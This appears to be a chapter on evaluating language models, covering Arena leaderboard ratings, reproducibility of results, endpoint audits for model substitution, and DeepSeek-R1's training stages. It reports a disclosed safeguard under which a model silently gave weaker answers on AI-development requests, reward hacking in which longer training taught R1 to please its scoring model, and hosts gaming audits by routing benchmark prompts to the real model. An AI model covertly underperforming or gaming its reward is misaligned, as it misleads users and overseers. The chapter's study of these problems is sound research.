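Some apparent failures come from the software around the model. When AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) first tried K3 in OpenCode, a coding harness, K3 couldn't start because Moonshot's servers rejected OpenCode's format for describing its tools. A request in a cleaner format worked. The blog switched to Moonshot's own harness and cautioned readers about headlines saying a model doesn't support tools. Beebom found that DeepSeek's app would not run prompts that mentioned certain political subjects, but a test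 through the app can't show whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter DeepSeek placed in front of them.

In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach found K3 very slow at first, even though Artificial Analysis had measured it at 62 tokens per second against 57 for Claude Opus 4.8. Within the first hour Dubach stopped noticing, although K3 had not become any faster. K3 may have seemed slow because it spent longer reasoning before it produced any useful text, which tokens per second would not show. If so, Dubach's impression was more informative than the measurement.

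### What informal tests catch

Dubach's waiting time is typical of what people learn from trying a model themselves. When Itzhak and colleagues asked their volunteers what benchmarks fail to measure, the most common answer was how well a model fits their style and way of working. The software developer Simon Willison asks each new model to write code for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) makes modest claims that one prompt is enough to support. He says the drawing gives a rough idea of what a simple task costs and whether the model has a basic sense of geometry. It also lets him compare releases from the same family, and K3's pelican was notably better than Kimi 2.5's.

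Itzhak and colleagues also tested whether the way a user phrases a request changes which model wins. They took 100 short programming problems from a public benchmark and described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have put it. If only one of two competing models wrote a program that worked, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges chose the answer that suited the user better.

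One of the pairs was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.1 and its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-5.1 won.

| Imaginary user | Original prompt | Rewritten for the user | Reworded neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3 | 77 | 6 |
| Intermediate learner | 1 | 55 | 2 |
| AI researcher | 8 | 43 | 10 |
| Advanced developer | 91 | 58 | 93 |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 tended to give short, direct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b explained at length, as a tutor would. The judges thought beginners would prefer the longer explanations. When the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won most of the time. Neutral rewording made almost no difference, so the information about the user caused the change.

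This result relies heavily on the AI judges. Two of the three were GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-20b themselves, and GPT-5.1 also rewrote prompts. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but their check of the personalised prompts was inconclusive. It is safer to conclude that a benchmark's bare prompts can favour one style of answer than to rely on the size of the reversal.

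### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. This solves several of the problems above, because voters don't know the models' names, they bring their own prompts, and there are many of them. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

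Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a rating $R$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is CAISI's formula with a second model in place of a task, and a program fits the ratings to the votes in the same way. If A is rated 20 points above B, $10^{-20/400}$ is 0.89, and A should win $1/1.89$, or about 53%, of their contests. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

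The rating model assumes that ratings are transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This lets Arena compare models that have not been tested head to head. The assumption fits less well if A is good at code, B at poetry and C at arithmetic, because the outcome then depends on what people ask.

Voters also have biases unrelated to the quality of an answer, such as a liking for long or heavily formatted text. Arena's remedy is called style control, which adds style to the formula. With $\theta$ for a model's rating on a logarithmic scale and $s$ for a feature such as the length of its answer,

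$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The program estimates $\gamma$ and the ratings together from the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, $\gamma$ is positive, and models no longer gain rating points just for writing more. The formula cannot fully separate this preference for length from real differences in quality, because a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer.

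Arena has since corrected for other biases in the same way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model conversations into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula before it counted the votes.

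### Where R1 and Kimi K3 rank

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that on January 24, 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place under style control with o1 and an experimental Gemini model. *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI's o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, by AI Code to Success, gives R1 a score of 1357, third overall without style control, and o1 a score of 1352. If those figures are right, voters should have preferred R1 to o1 about 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Voters still rated the two similarly on November 22, 2026, when o1 ranked 168th and R1 ranked 175th.

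Kimi K3 did almost as well at first. The July ranking in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) placed K3 in the overall top ten and first in front-end coding, which builds the part of a website or app that users see. TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test* (2026) reported the coding result as a win over Claude Fable 5.

K3's overall rank has fallen since then, but its rating has hardly changed. IT之家 listed it 12th in early September, with 1489 points. By November 22 it was 22nd with 1488, according to IT之家, because proprietary developers had released stronger models. K3 was still the highest-ranked open-weight model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527.

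The gap of 39 points means voters can be expected to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to K3 about 56% of the time. One person comparing the two would need more than 600 prompts to detect such a preference reliably. For everyday conversation, the best open-weight model is therefore close enough to the best proprietary one that few users could tell from experience which is better.

K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer and generally stronger model, was only 29th, with 1482 points. In a slightly earlier version of Arena's table, its score had a margin of error of 10 points either way, based on about 4,000 votes, while K3's had a margin of four points, based on 41,000. It isn't yet clear from the votes whether people prefer K3.1 Pro or K3.

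### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They analysed data on two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this.

Their best-known finding is that companies could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it launched Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten. The team found no academic laboratory doing the same.

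Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same small model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

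A rough calculation supports the 11 points. In Arena's November 2026 table, models with about 3,500 votes have margins of error of around 10 points, which implies a standard error of about five. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean:

$$2.25 \times 5 \approx 11$$

For Meta's 27 variants, the figure would be about 10. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of contests, but scores at the top of the leaderboard are close together. On November 22, an extra 11 points would have moved the model in 15th place up to a tie for sixth.

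This calculation applies only to identical copies. Real variants differ, and a company that tests many of them learns which one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it helps companies find their best models. That is true if "best" means most popular on Arena, but a friendlier tone or a more attractive layout can raise a rating without making the model better at mathematics or programming.

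The paper's other main criticism concerns how data from the contests is distributed. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data by taking part in contests, and OpenAI's received 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models in the study together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure covered only fully open models, and the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

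LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of them. This is reasonable for a popular website, but it puts other developers at a disadvantage because the companies already at the top learn the most about what voters ask. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt that LMArena sends to it. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers, which is common for open-weight models, can generally ask for only 20% of the data.

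Singh and colleagues also tried to measure how much Arena data helps a model. They trained a small model on a mixture of examples and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result isn't evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 questions and an AI judge. That is slightly overstated, since rankings on ArenaHard closely resemble those on Arena, but the experiment doesn't establish how many rating points a company would gain.

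LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark which models it had retired. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would count as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena did not accept the paper's main recommendation, to publish the score of every private variant. It said it had always published results only for publicly available models.

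### Llama 4

The Llama 4 launch in April 2025 is the clearest case of a company tuning a model for votes. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, with an Arena score of 1417, then the second highest. That score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The downloadable weights were for a different version, which ranked 32nd when Arena tested it and 260th in November 2026.

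Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers thought the score belonged to the model they could download. People found the mismatch quickly because they could run the released weights and compare the answers. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a proprietary model on Arena was the same version as the one on sale.

### Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compare very differently in public votes and in independent benchmarks. In Arena's table from mid-November 2026, K3 was 20th with 1487 points. OpenAI's highest entry was 23rd with 1485, so GPT-6 Astra, which Arena had added to the text leaderboard in September, had at most 1485. Each score has a margin of error of four points, so GPT-6 Astra was at best level with K3.

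Benchmarks put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead of K3. One version of Epoch AI's *Models*, which ranks models by the Capabilities Index, gives first place, with 166 points, to a model that OpenAI released on September 3, evidently GPT-6 Astra. All of the top ten are proprietary, and the tenth has 158 points. If Epoch AI had rated K3 by then, K3 was at least eight points behind GPT-6 Astra, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, K3 only matched a proprietary model released three months before K3's weights.

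The most likely reason is that the two methods use different questions. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of everyday chat. Both models can answer most everyday questions correctly, so voters decide by tone, length and layout. Benchmarks contain many tasks that one model completes and the other fails.

Suppose GPT-6 Astra gives a visibly better answer in 5% of conversations and wins the vote in all of them. K3 would still tie overall if voters preferred its style in just 52.6% of the rest. Voters may also miss some of GPT-6 Astra's better answers, because people who ask hard questions often can't check the replies.

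The same thing happens between models from a single company. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had 1503 points on November 22, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November, had 1502, although Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index. Arena's near-tie is probably the better guide for someone who mainly wants help with emails and general questions, but it could be badly misleading for long programming tasks. Since June 2026, Arena has had a separate leaderboard for such work, with ratings based on votes and on how often users retry a request or express disapproval.

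## Whether a result can be repeated

Repeating an experiment on a language model can mean running the same test on the same system or looking for the same finding on a different one. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result with the original authors' materials and "replicability" for getting it with independently developed ones, as quoted in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025).

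Someone who runs DeepSeek-R1's weights on AIME 2024 with DeepSeek's settings is trying to reproduce its score of 79.8%. DeepSeek also found that worked examples in the prompt lower R1's scores, and someone who tests this on Kimi K3 is trying to replicate the finding. Researchers need R1 itself to reproduce the score, but they could still test the finding about prompts on other models if every copy of R1 disappeared.

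### Three problems with proprietary models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that proprietary models are generally unsuitable for research on how language models behave. They describe three problems, which they call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

Versioning is a problem because a company can change the system behind a model's name. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and OpenAI could change which one users got by default. Companies also retire old versions, after which nobody can check results that depend on them.

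Credit assignment is the difficulty, described earlier, of telling the model's contribution apart from that of hidden prompts, filters, search and other components.

Many experiments need the probabilities a model assigns to words, but a proprietary service mainly returns text. In one example, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something to use instead. A model that has learned how objects behave should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is some other word. Anyone with the weights can look up both probabilities. Asking a proprietary model which word is more plausible is a different test, because the result also depends on how well the model answers questions.

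Some services return a little more than text. In March 2025, OpenAI's API could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). In the sweater example, these probabilities help only if both words are among the 20.

The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdict on each research aim.

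| Research aim | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only with a fix for versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only with fixes for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only with fixes for all three problems | Yes |
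| Explain behaviour from internal states | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

The first two rows cover a lot of useful work. If a proprietary model writes a correct mathematical proof, nobody needs to run the model again, because anyone can check the proof. Michaelov and colleagues also accept proprietary models in research on how widely used products affect people, where the product itself is the subject of study.

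### Comparing proprietary models anyway

The verdict on comparing models is the hardest to accept because, taken literally, it would rule out most of the evidence on how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. Every estimate of that lag requires scores for proprietary models.

The best reply is that many comparisons are between products. A company choosing between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wants to know which does its work better this month, and doesn't care whether the better results come from the model or a hidden prompt. Michaelov and colleagues accept part of this. They say that if versioning were fixed, researchers could compare proprietary systems as complete commercial products, but still couldn't explain why one did better.

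Versioning matters more when the difference between models is small. CAISI found GPT-5.5 ahead of V4 Pro by 34 points on PortBench, and an unannounced change would have to be enormous to account for that gap. A one-point lead could easily disappear with the next update. OpenAI lets users choose a dated version and promises not to make changes that affect that version's outputs, although Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well this promise holds. OpenAI also doesn't promise to keep the version available forever.

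A comparison that nobody can rerun is still evidence of how the models performed when they were tested. The claim that proprietary models are unsuitable for comparison therefore goes too far for large differences with a recorded test date, especially those that several testers have found independently. It holds for small differences and for explanations of why one model does better. For example, an outside researcher has no way to support the claim that GPT-5.5 beats V4 Pro because of its training data.

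### How proprietary services change

The best-known evidence that proprietary models change over time is from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, performance varied by up to 60% between versions, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

The models' behaviour had clearly changed, but they had not necessarily become worse at mathematics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test contained only prime numbers. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "no" scores zero, even if neither knows any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor also tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that all the versions were mostly guessing, because some nearly always answered "yes" and others "no". OpenAI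 has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat either test on them.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against helping people develop competing language models. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the description of this safeguard in the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's safety. On requests about subjects such as training infrastructure or chip design, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or applying a small amount of extra training. Users would get a weaker answer without being told.

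Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 ordinary questions would have 0.15 affected requests on average, so most published scores would hardly change. But a benchmark about building language models might have triggered the safeguard on most of its questions, and the tester would have seen a low score and concluded that Fable was bad at the subject.

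Researchers objected strongly, and within about a day Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, though the limit itself remained. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could be narrower and make fewer mistakes, whereas a visible one has to be more robust because users can probe it.

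That is an advantage for ordinary users, but testers are better off with visible fallbacks, even if there are more of them. Testers can count visible fallbacks, as Moonshot AI did on its in-house coding test, but they can't correct for weakened answers that look like any others.

### Why identical weights give different answers

A tester who keeps a copy of a model's open weights can rerun the same version later. But the same weights can give different results on different machines and under different settings, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that companies hosting open-weight models for paying customers also solve the versioning problem.

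One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and the chips split them into parts that run at the same time. The split can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The scores used to choose the next token therefore vary slightly between runs. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one comes first, and every later token then follows from a different text. This numerical nondeterminism can occur even at temperature zero.

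Reasoning models give it more opportunities. If the choice of token changes with probability $q$ at each step, the chance of at least one change in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, a 30-token answer would change about 0.3% of the time. A reasoning trace of 8,793 tokens, R1's average on a set of competition problems, would change 58% of the time. Many of the altered traces would still reach the same final answer, so a benchmark average should vary much less than the text.

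Testers can avoid this variation by handling one request at a time with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *API-TAIL* when they scored text with open-weight models, and their results were identical to the last bit. Commercial services usually process many customers' requests together because this is much cheaper. Michaelov and colleagues report that the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer fully deterministic output.

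### Quantization

Quantization changes the weights themselves by rounding them to fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. A host can save memory this way, since a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Low precision isn't always a departure from the original, since Moonshot's own files for Kimi K3 already use four bits.

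Cai and colleagues tested whether quantization detectably changes a model's writing. They generated text with four open-weight models, in their original form and in 8-bit versions, and trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart, using 10,000 samples from each. The classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same method distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one family with about 80%.

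The quantized models therefore wrote in much the same style as the originals. They may still have been less accurate, since right and wrong answers can be written in the same style. CAISI's check of an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 is better evidence about accuracy, and it found no noticeable loss on two tests. But neither study tested 4-bit storage or long tasks with tools, where small errors have more time to build up.

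Customers can't learn the precision by asking the model either. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A host can also change the name a model gives by adding a line to the prompt.

### Auditing the hosts

An endpoint is a network address at which a company serves a model to paying users. Someone who pays for an open-weight model through an endpoint can't see which files the host has loaded. The host could save money by sending some or all requests to a smaller model.

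*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that requires the model's weights. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API endpoint and generates many with a private copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer by how well the private copy predicts its words, then notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Ranks that cluster at one end over many prompts suggest that the model or its settings differ.

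The difference may be innocent, though. A host might use another temperature or add an instruction of its own to every prompt. Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to tolerate such differences and still catch a host that secretly replaces the model. They use the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's predicted probabilities at that position. An answer from the claimed model should have a $z$ near zero, while an answer from another model often contains a few words to which the claimed model assigns very low probability.

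The audit first finds the temperature that brings the average $z$ of all the answers closest to zero, which corrects for differences that affect every answer. It then counts the answers with a $z$ above 3. To set a limit on that count, the team ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a limit high enough for all of them to pass. In an audit of 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight.

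Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. They tested the audit on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. None of the 26 failed more than 6.9% of simulated audits. To measure detection, they mixed answers from cheaper models into answers from the real one. The table shows how often the audit caught a host that replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of 200 requests.

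| Replacement model | Short answers | Longer answers, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The audit is good at detecting when a model has been replaced with an unrelated one, but much worse when the replacement is the previous release of the same model. The first two rows show the same replacement model served by two companies. On longer answers, the audit caught it 69% of the time from one company and never from the other, so how a company serves a model can affect these tests as much as which model it serves.

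The study's description of the endpoints may be its most useful part for repeatability. Providers said they stored weights at 8 bits for 14 of the 26 honest endpoints and at 16 bits for four, and did not state the precision for the other eight. Mei and colleagues set aside ten further endpoints as special cases. Eight of these used roughly 4-bit weights, six ignored the requested temperature, and two added their own system prompt, with some endpoints doing more than one of these. If a researcher reports using a temperature of 0.5 through one of those six, that setting had no effect.

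An earlier study by the same team found that even the developer's endpoint applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared. If the audit had not included penalties among the legitimate configurations, it would have falsely flagged Qwen3.8's developer up to 27% of the time on short answers.

Mei and colleagues based the label "honest" on what the hosts disclosed and on a short test of the temperature setting, and could not inspect the servers. The low failure rates make frequent substitution by a very different model unlikely, but a host that occasionally used a closely related model could have passed.

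### Right model, different behaviour

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, asked a stricter question in August 2026, which was whether hosts of a DeepSeek model behave like DeepSeek's own API. They sent each endpoint 600 requests for a single token, spread over 12 fixed prompts, and compared how often each token appeared with DeepSeek's probabilities. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

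$$D = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the host's frequency for outcome $i$ and $p_i$ is DeepSeek's probability. The result is zero if the two are identical.

After a correction for small samples, DeepSeek's API scored −0.0007 against its own probabilities, which is effectively zero. The six other hosts scored between 0.12 (DeepInfra) and 0.57 (Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service), and all six differences were statistically significant. If DeepSeek's API chose evenly between two tokens, a host that chose one of them 74% of the time would score 0.12, and one that chose it 97% of the time would score 0.57.

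This is compatible with API-TAIL's finding that honest endpoints pass. API-TAIL tests whether an endpoint could be running the right model under some reasonable configuration, while Ventor-QTest checks whether it gives the same output as one particular endpoint. A host that runs the right weights with different software or settings can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Wu and colleagues say that their test can't identify the cause. They work for Tencent, which also sells cloud services, and none of the seven endpoints was Tencent's.

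It is less clear whether the differences affect benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues found little connection between their measurements and accuracy on GPQA Diamond. CAISI used the same benchmark to check its installation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the check could have missed such differences even though the scores matched.

Long tasks may be more sensitive to differences between hosts. Wu and colleagues also had each endpoint write 20 texts of 500 tokens, and DigitalOcean's texts showed the largest occasional deviations from DeepSeek's probabilities. On Terminal-Bench, DigitalOcean's success rate was 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model's output and 13.6% on the quarter with the most. But longer tasks are usually harder on any host, and DigitalOcean's disadvantage did not grow steadily with exposure. The team also ran the benchmark and the audit at different times,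 so these results are only a reason to investigate further.

Neither audit can stop a host determined to cheat. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the real model, while sending all other prompts to a cheaper one. Benchmark scores would then be repeatable but misleading. API-TAIL makes this harder by using ordinary conversations, mathematics and code as prompts.

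### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further to notice and correct its own mistakes, and Shumer published benchmark scores that rivalled those of the best proprietary models.

Outsiders downloaded the weights and could not reproduce the scores. When Artificial Analysis tested the weights, Reflection did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a private endpoint. The endpoint did better, but users soon reported signs that its answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October, he published evaluation code and said a bug in the original version had inflated some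 of the mathematics scores.

A reader of the original table could not have told apart faulty files, a bug in the scoring code and a different model behind an endpoint. Outsiders were able to find the mismatch within days because the weights were published. The private endpoint did not help resolve it, because testers could not tell which model was answering.

### Rerunning published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published research that used OpenAI's models. They started with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's services. Only 18 of these seemed to come with complete materials, and they could get only five to run. They then repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study.

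Two of the five were partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible. The table gives some of the original scores and the range that contained the middle 95% of the new ones.

| Task | Original score | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code from Python (% correct) | 79.9 | 45.6–55.3 |
| Translating code from Go (% correct) | 85.5 | 50.1–54.5 |
| Summarising Java code | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
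| Summarising PHP code | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
| Finding security flaws (precision, %) | 75.2 | 53.1–81.5 |
| Parsing Mac system logs | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 |

Some scores fell and others rose, so the models had not simply become worse. The result for security flaws counts as reproduced only because precision varied so widely, from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same experiment. A paper that reported a single run could have published almost any figure in that range.

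Not all of this is OpenAI's fault. The code translation study did not state which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The drop of about 30 points could come from a different version, changes in the service or differences in the surrounding software. The most common obstacle among the 18 papers was missing files, which would equally prevent a study of an open-weight model from being repeated. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that OpenAI had retired models used in at least four papers. The team did not try to repeat any studies that used only open-weight models, so it can't say whether those would have been more reproducible.

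Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025 for seven kinds of problem, such as missing code or unclear versions, but did not rerun the studies. Only 13.3% of the papers had none of these problems. Access or licence problems affected 35.9%, code problems 35.5% and version problems 32.2%.

The share of papers missing version information rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. Most of the later papers came from three top conferences that formally review code and data, so lower publication standards are unlikely to explain the increase. Siddiq and colleagues attribute it to the growing use of proprietary APIs, which they count as an access problem. Their figures fit this explanation, since 43% of the papers with access problems also had version problems, compared with 26% of the rest. However,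 their overall figures partly reflect how they define an access problem.

Using an open-weight model does not guarantee that a result can be repeated, because hardware can affect the output even when the weights are identical. Of the 640 papers, 572 did not mention the hardware.

### What a paper needs to record

The table combines advice from Michaelov and colleagues and from Siddiq and colleagues. The column for hosted models also uses findings from the endpoint audits.

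| | Proprietary model | Open-weight model through a host | Open-weight model on the researcher's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version, and whether through an app or an API | Exact version, name of the host and its stated precision | Download link, release tag or commit hash, and precision |
| Dates | Every run | Every run | Download |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit and effort level | The same, with a check that the host applies them | The same, with any random seed |
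| Surroundings | Tools, refusals, fallbacks and any published system prompt | The same, with any penalties the host adds | Chip, operating system and versions of all software |
| Materials to publish | Prompts, sample requests and answers, scoring code | The same | Prompts, scoring code, a packaged copy of the software and, if the licence allows, the weights |

For all three, the paper should report how many times the authors ran each test and how much the results varied. In the security study above, readers would have learned more from this than from the average.

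None of these records can make a retired model available again. But if researchers publish every answer the model gave, and not just samples, other people can still check the grading, count the refusals and try a different scoring rule. This is easy for most benchmarks, although the organisers of a held-out test may not allow it because the answers could reveal the questions.

Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject papers that draw conclusions from proprietary models without addressing the three problems. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that any study of a proprietary model should include at least one open-weight model. The second proposal is easier to follow and would preserve more of the research. When the proprietary model is no longer available, later researchers could still run the open-weight one. If they got the original score, they would know that the prompts and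 scoring code still worked.

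## Whether the training can be repeated

Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek-R1 and repeat a test of it. Repeating the training is much harder, because DeepSeek described its method at length but did not release the data or the training code. Outside teams have reproduced parts of the result on much smaller models. These reproductions are good evidence that the method works, but they can't show whether DeepSeek's account of its training is complete.

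### From the base model to R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which had learned to continue text from 14.8 trillion tokens but had no training as an assistant. It made R1-Zero from this model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers in the right format. R1 took four more stages, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*:

1. DeepSeek collected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero. Human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of the results. This produced a version called Dev1.
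2. Reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, produced Dev2.
3. A model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of a larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set to make Dev3.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps, turned Dev3 into R1. In the last 400 steps, part of the reward came from models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training taught the model to please the scoring model while its programming got worse.

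| Version | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IF-Eval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | Aider-Polyglot (editing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

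R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 on AIME and better on GPQA. The later stages mostly made the model better at following instructions, answering open-ended requests and editing code. DeepSeek's main scientific claim is that rewarding correct answers is enough to produce long and effective reasoning. Someone who only wants to test that claim can try to repeat R1-Zero's training and skip the other four stages.

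### Group relative policy optimization

The reinforcement learning method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

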